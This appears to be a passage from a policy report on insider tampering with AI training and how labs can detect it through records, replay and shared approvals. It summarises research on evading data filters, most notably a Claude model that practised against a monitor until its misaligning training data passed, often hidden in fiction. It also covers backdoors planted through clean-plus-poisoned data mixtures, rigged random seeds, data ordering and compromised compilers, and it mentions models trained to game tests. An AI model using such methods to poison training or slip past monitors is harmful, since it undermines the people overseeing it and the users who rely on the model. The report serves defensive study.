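In that case a good record would help the auditor more than reading the data, because it would include the sentence that gave the teacher its preference. If the engineer had left that sentence out, regenerating a sample of the answers from the record would produce different text.

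An insider who can test her data against the lab's filter has another advantage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers call the setup deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. But an engineer with access to the filter could do the same, so a lab should limit and log how often anyone runs data through it.

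*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows that a screen can miss harmful data even if nobody designed the data to evade it. The experiment trained models on seven false facts, using two versions of the data, only one of which made the model misaligned. Two automatic screens checked 400 answers from each dataset and flagged none of the datasets as harmful. A simple word-counting program told the two versions apart with 89 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 60 per cent on a fact it had not seen, where guessing would give 50. The program had learned the wording of particular facts, not a general way to recognise harmful data.

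### When clean data makes poisoned data work

All these screens assess the data separately from the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can be harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new copy trained on all the lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

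Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always appear together, so training can link German to either, and it favours the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simple model of this gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q × n<sub>c</sub>))

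L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the name appears. There are n<sub>p</sub> poisoned and n<sub>c</sub> clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a is how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c is how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name.

With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to 76 per cent. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 per cent. The formula fits the shape of the results, but it can't explain why one model did learn German from a very large number of poisoned lists alone.

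The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training set was ordinary answers without the instruction, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent.

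The models were small, and nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights of a second model, it learned to answer in German, but in most runs it stopped doing so later in training. This somewhat supports the view that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. The test-gaming experiment also used LoRA, but it did not rely on subliminal learning.

Approving datasets one at a time is therefore not enough for a lab. One reviewer might train a test model on the engineer's dataset, see no change and sign, while a colleague does the same with a clean dataset in the same format. Both reviewers sign honestly, but training on the two datasets together still plants a backdoor, so somebody has to test the final mixture and sign off on it.

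Clarke and colleagues see a similar risk in distillation from several specialists, which DeepSeek uses. If the coding specialist has an unwanted trait, the other specialists' clean answers could teach the final model to show it only when writing code. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example, but have not tested whether this works.

### The seed and the order of the data

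An insider may be able to tamper with a model without touching the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, replacing them with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the finished model give a different answer by slightly changing an input.

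"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that no efficient test can distinguish a model with such a backdoor from an honest one, even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A replay would match perfectly because it would reuse the random numbers in the record. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, as proofs in cryptography usually do. It covers two simple kinds of classifier and doesn't extend to language models.

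This attack requires the insider to write the random numbers directly. If the approved code calculates them all from a short seed, she can only try different seeds. A million attempts give her a million sets of numbers to choose from, which is far less freedom than writing her own.

Public randomness also removes that choice. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. A lab could freeze its code and data, then take the seed from a lottery draw on a date it had announced. The freeze has to come before the draw, because otherwise the engineer could keep adding harmless files until the shuffled order suited her.

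An insider can also influence the model through the order of the training examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov and colleagues, describes attacks that change only this order and leave the data and the model's design alone. The model's accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points in some tests and by 80 in others. A chosen order could also introduce a backdoor.

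An insider can't choose the order of the training data if it comes from a public seed and the code doesn't let anyone skip or repeat data by hand. But labs often order data on purpose, for instance by saving the best text for last. Such a schedule is part of the approved code, so somebody has to judge whether it makes sense. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, no seed can fix the order in advance, so an insider who could delay certain jobs would still have some influence over it.

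A fresh seed for fine-tuning does nothing about a backdoor that came from the base model's random starting weights, so the lab needs public randomness from the start of pretraining.

### Replaying a run with the same faulty tools

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on compilers also applies to replay. He imagined changing a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and the clean source would still produce a tampered compiler every time.

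Training depends on many tools of this kind, from the GPU compiler to the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. Suppose an insider altered the compiler so that one kernel slightly changed the gradients for certain text. The source code and data would still be exactly what the lab approved. An auditor who used the same compiler, or the lab's saved kernels, would report a match, as with a change hidden in RepOps.

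Programmers can expose Thompson's trick with diverse double-compiling. Alice has a compiler's source code and a suspect binary that was supposedly made by using the compiler to compile its own source. She compiles the source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the source again. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with and compilation is deterministic, she gets an exact copy of it. To fool her, the saboteur would have had to tamper with the unrelated compiler in a matching way.

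An auditor can replay training steps on independent software, preferably on another manufacturer's chips. The second system has to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, as the CPU programs by Badash and colleagues and by Cankaya do for parts of the work. These programs are so slow that they could check only a few operations from a large run. Such a check would expose a kernel that interfered at every step, but probably not one that interfered at ten steps out of 350,000.

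For those, an approximate check may be the best option. The auditor repeats many steps on an independent system at full speed, without trying to match the original bit for bit, and looks for differences too large to come from rounding. A big change to the weights would stand out, but a small one could fall within the tolerance, as it could in proof-of-learning.

The two systems are independent only in the parts they don't share. If both use the same tokenizer library, a fault in it will produce the same wrong tokens in both. The program that calculates the hashes also needs a second version.

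### What investigators can do with the record

A lab with a perfect record is still in a much better position than a lab without one, because it can investigate.

Suppose users notice that an assistant keeps playing down one company's faults. The record contains a fixed list of everything that could have caused this: nine million fine-tuning examples, the rubrics, the teachers, the code and the seed. A search for the company's name might find three thousand examples, which two people could read in a week. If they find nothing, they can move on to the teachers and the rubrics. Without proof of claim 2, they could never be sure that the model was trained on exactly the data in the folder.

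Investigators also have an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose her examples first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Investigators could use a detector from 2028 to search data from 2026, if the lab has kept that data. The hashes stop the engineer from going back and disguising her conversations better.

There is also a mathematical reason to think investigators can work out what triggers a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a poisoned model has to learn from examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models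 with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked well for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

The defender still has to obtain those examples, and an attacker can make triggers rare. The result also does not cover backdoors that come from direct edits to the weights, tampered random numbers or specially optimised inputs. A lab that has proved claim 2 and used public randomness has ruled out the first two of these. An insider then has to plant a backdoor through the data, where Kaneko's argument gives investigators the best chance. If they find her examples in the record, they have the sample they need.

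Investigators who suspect a batch of data can retrain without it. They go back to the last checkpoint before the model saw the batch, mask the suspect examples so that all the others keep their positions, and repeat the rest of the stage. In a deterministic run, any difference between the original and retrained models must come from the masked examples. Searching ten datasets by dropping half of the remaining suspects each time would take about four runs. At the earlier estimate of $2 million for repeating all of DeepSeek's post-training, four runs would cost at most $8 million.

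Clarke and colleagues' results show how an investigator could blame the wrong dataset. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would make them look harmless, since they do nothing by themselves. Removing the 100,000 clean lists would make the German answers disappear, so an investigator might blame whoever supplied the clean data. Removing each dataset in turn from the full mixture shows that the backdoor needs both. Investigators have to look at how each dataset was made to work out which is at fault, and they would find the answer in the record of the teacher's instructions.

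*Follow the Gradient* (2026) explores a way to find suspect training examples with less retraining. It checks whether an example's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradients from a model's harmful answers. In its experiments, the training data is insecure code and the harmful answers are about other subjects, so a text search would miss the link. If the method proves reliable, investigators could rank millions of examples by how suspicious they are and read the top few hundred, but they would need the exact data and weights.

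The record also makes somebody answerable for each input. The engineer signed her conversations, and so did the colleague who approved them. She can say that the data looked harmless, and with subliminal data nobody could prove otherwise from the text alone. That excuse is harder to believe if the record shows that she supplied three datasets over two years and that retraining without any of them removes the same bias. The same evidence would clear a colleague whose data was only in the same run.

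## Who keeps the records, who approves and who re-runs

Others can use the record to hold the engineer accountable for her conversations only if she can't edit it. The same goes for the people who run the logging system and those who run the company. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means nobody can both make a change and approve it, or do the work and keep the only record of it.

Banerjee and Aarne apply this idea inside an AI company. Two other proposals come from work on international agreements, where a government wants to check training it can't watch. Both were designed for rival states, but they also had to specify who holds the log and who re-runs the training.

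### Records that the company keeps itself

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the served model's weights against a reference hash at regular intervals. Several people would have to authorise a release, and someone independent would confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. A log would record who approved the release, which tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. Investigators could later compare the model's behaviour with this recorded intent.

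The company would keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require more than one person to authorise a change, and re-hash the files from time to time. It would also log every filter and transformation, and label web text with its source address and date and each synthetic example with the name of the model that wrote it. It would check data from outside suppliers more closely.

The filters need protection too, since an insider could replace a good filter with a worse one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting examples that the company knows to be malicious. If a filter lets them through, somebody may have tampered with it. The insider must not know which examples are planted, or she could write a filter that catches them and little else. Dividing work on the filters between teams also helps, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it slows people down and concentrates power in the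 few who know the whole pipeline.

Banerjee and Aarne call deterministic training runs that outsiders can audit a "promising direction" that needs more research. They worry about storage, but a company can avoid most of that problem by hashing every step and saving only occasional checkpoints. Deciding who does the audit is harder. They don't name anyone to hold the log or repeat the run, so a company could follow their list and still leave the storage, the log and the replay to the same department.

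### Records that leave the company

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed putting part of the record in the chips. Firmware, the low-level software built into each chip, would freeze the chip at random moments and hash whatever part of the model's weights was in its memory. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the government trusts. The moments must be random because the company could otherwise load harmless weights just before each hash.

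The company keeps the weights, data, settings and checkpoints from every run. An inspector picks some chips, checks them for physical tampering and reads the hashes stored on them. The company then has to show which run produced each hash. An isolated cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of that run and reports only whether the company passed. A failure leads to an investigation.

Shavit designed the plan for very large runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average. By Shavit's estimate, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. But if an engineer privately trained a tampered copy on 64 of those chips for one day, the same inspections would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it over the following year.

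The company could do much better by reading every chip's log itself. Her run would leave about six snapshots, none of which would match a declared run. The company might then learn about the tampered copy before she could swap it in.

The plan is weaker against data that she slips into a declared run. As in proof-of-learning, the repeated segment only has to end close to the recorded weights, so the effect of a few hundred extra examples could fall within the tolerance.

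Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes even less trust, treating a government and all its companies as one party that might cheat. It lists example rules that rival states might agree on. Under one, developers would commit to all their checkpoints and intermediate training data by sending hashes, not the files themselves, to at least one independent body.

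To check such rules, devices on a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic going in and out. An optical splitter would send each hash to the company and the verifier at the same time, and both would store it. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to an isolated room in its own building. The room would hold at least three groups of computers, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group would repeat the work, and a result would leave the room only if every group got the same result.

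| | Banerjee and Aarne | Shavit | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the log | The company, by default | The chips or a trusted server hold hashes; the company holds the rest | Both sides hold the hashes; the company holds the data |
| Who can alter it | Nobody alone, if the storage and joint approval work | Someone who can defeat the chip's security without leaving traces | Neither side alone |
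| Who re-runs | Independent auditors, not named | A cluster that both sides trust | Computers chosen by each side and a third party |
| After a mismatch | The logs support an investigation | Investigation | Missing data counts as failure; a different result leads to an investigation |

Cankaya explains why the parties have to agree beforehand on what an investigation will involve, but leaves the details out of scope. The checks deter nobody if a cheat can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. A lab with faulty GPUs also has to choose whether to treat a mismatch as a malfunction or as tampering, so it should decide before a run starts who investigates and who can hold back the release.

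Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. Checking training would be harder than checking the use of finished models, because the GPUs in a training run exchange far more data. The devices would have to surround the whole cluster or keep up with the traffic inside it.

### An engineer, an administrator and a chief executive

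Suppose a company requires two people to approve every change to its data or code, sends a copy of its log to an outside organisation, and lets outside reviewers read what it approved. How well this works depends on who the insider is:

| Insider | Two-person approval | Log held outside the company | Outside review of approved inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Stops her, unless a colleague signs without reading | Preserves the names of those who signed | May catch what the colleague missed |
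| Administrator of the logging system | He can switch it off or forge a signature | Exposes deleted entries, and missing ones if somebody also replays the run | May catch data that he logged under a forged signature |
| Chief executive | Employees sign as instructed | Preserves the evidence | The only one of the three that could stop the change |

The engineer's two hundred conversations can't enter the dataset until a second person signs for them. The training job must also refuse any file without two signatures, or she could put hers straight into the training folder. She may still find a busy colleague who will sign without checking. The company can make this harder by picking the second signer at random from another team and showing them the actual conversations instead of her summary.

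The administrator runs the software that enforces the two-person rule. He can add the conversations and then either sign with a new key created in a colleague's name, or let the change through and delete the log entry afterwards. If the company sends the log's root hash to an outside organisation every hour, he has less than an hour to delete the entry. After that, deleting it would make the next consistency proof fail.

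He could also keep the change out of the log from the start, and the outside copy would still look consistent. To catch this, somebody outside his department has to replay the training with only the inputs listed in that copy. The conversations aren't listed, so the replayed weights won't match the originals. The company therefore has a good reason to pay for a replay even if it trusts its log.

A replay won't expose a forged approval, because the forgery puts the conversations on the list. The outside organisation could notify people of every signature in their name, through a channel the administrator doesn't control, so a colleague who never approved the conversations would notice. It would also help if another department issued the signing keys.

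A chief executive may not have to break any rule to pass these checks. He can describe the conversations as a product decision and tell two employees to sign. The log is then complete, the replay matches, and claims 1 to 3 are formally true. The prompt that xAI chose for Grok in July 2025 would have passed in the same way.

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as examples of what can happen when powerful people aren't accountable.

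The outside log helps because the chief executive can't later delete the approval or claim that an employee acted alone. To prevent the change, a reviewer he can't dismiss has to read what the company approved and be able to delay the release. The reviewer should choose what to read from the outside copy of the log, since the company might otherwise leave out important files. Reading may not be enough, because the poisoned answers in Draganov and colleagues' experiments looked harmless. The reviewer would also need the instructions used to generate any model-written data, and enough computing power to retrain without a suspect dataset.

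A company could also give one of the two signatures to someone who reports to the board. The chief executive would then need a second person's genuine agreement, just as the engineer does.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development by 1 January 2027. AI would search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. One stated reason is to make sure that insiders haven't manipulated training. The public version leaves out some security details and mentions neither deterministic replay nor a copy of the records outside the company. Without an outside copy, the records would help less against the administrator, who might be able to alter them, than against the engineer.

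The company has made some progress on claim 1. It built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production servers come from a particular set of weights. To do this, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic has cut back one check that bears on claim 4. In May 2026 it was aiming to check systematically whether its training data fitted the published principles for its Claude models, and it tried this on a representative sample of post-training data and rewards. By October it had stopped doing this routinely, because it had found nothing in the sample that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is a fair reason to drop a test of general data quality, but it is weak evidence about insider tampering, since a random sample would probably miss two hundred conversations among millions of examples.

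Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that once AI can automate AI research, companies have strong controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls should account for unauthorised changes to models. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

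Under the same policy, the company's reports on catastrophic risk need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic adding little risk to what other developers already create.

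Outside review is required when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They review the company's reasoning about risk, which isn't the same as reading its training data. A separate outside review about once a year checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

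Evaluators who work inside the company might come closer to what the chief executive's case requires. Anthropic has committed to embedding some and plans to publish a policy proposal on this by 15 December 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to do this work. To check for insider tampering, the evaluators would need access to the approval log and the data.

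Anthropic's plans are not evidence of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other developers do. Google's 2024 plan to tie each model to the account of the program that trained it would protect the weights but not the choice of training data.

### Standards and law

RAND, a research institute, has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, with security levels that depend on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity, and they make four recommendations to the US government:

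- Test the defences. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms tried to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer first. By the third year, taking part could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
- Write voluntary standards. NIST would cover data records, signed-off changes and insider monitoring. The first level would protect against insiders and criminal groups with up to $1 million and about ten experienced people.
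- Share warnings. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where developers and security agencies exchange information about attacks. Companies would need legal protection to discuss poisoning with competitors, since existing antitrust exemptions may not cover it.
- Pay for research. Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, for detecting tampered models, securing infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

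Of the four, the tests would be the most useful against the administrator, because they could show whether one person can bypass both the approvals and the log. None of them would require a company to keep its log elsewhere or let outsiders read its approved data, so a determined chief executive would face few new obstacles.

California's SB 53 places legal duties on frontier developers. Anthropic's compliance framework for the law covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. One company's framework isn't enough to establish whether the law requires training records that would let someone replay a run, or a second person's approval for changes to data. This report leaves the same questions open for the EU's AI Act.

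The law on punishing an insider is also uncertain. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether it covers an employee who tampers with a model through access the company gave her.
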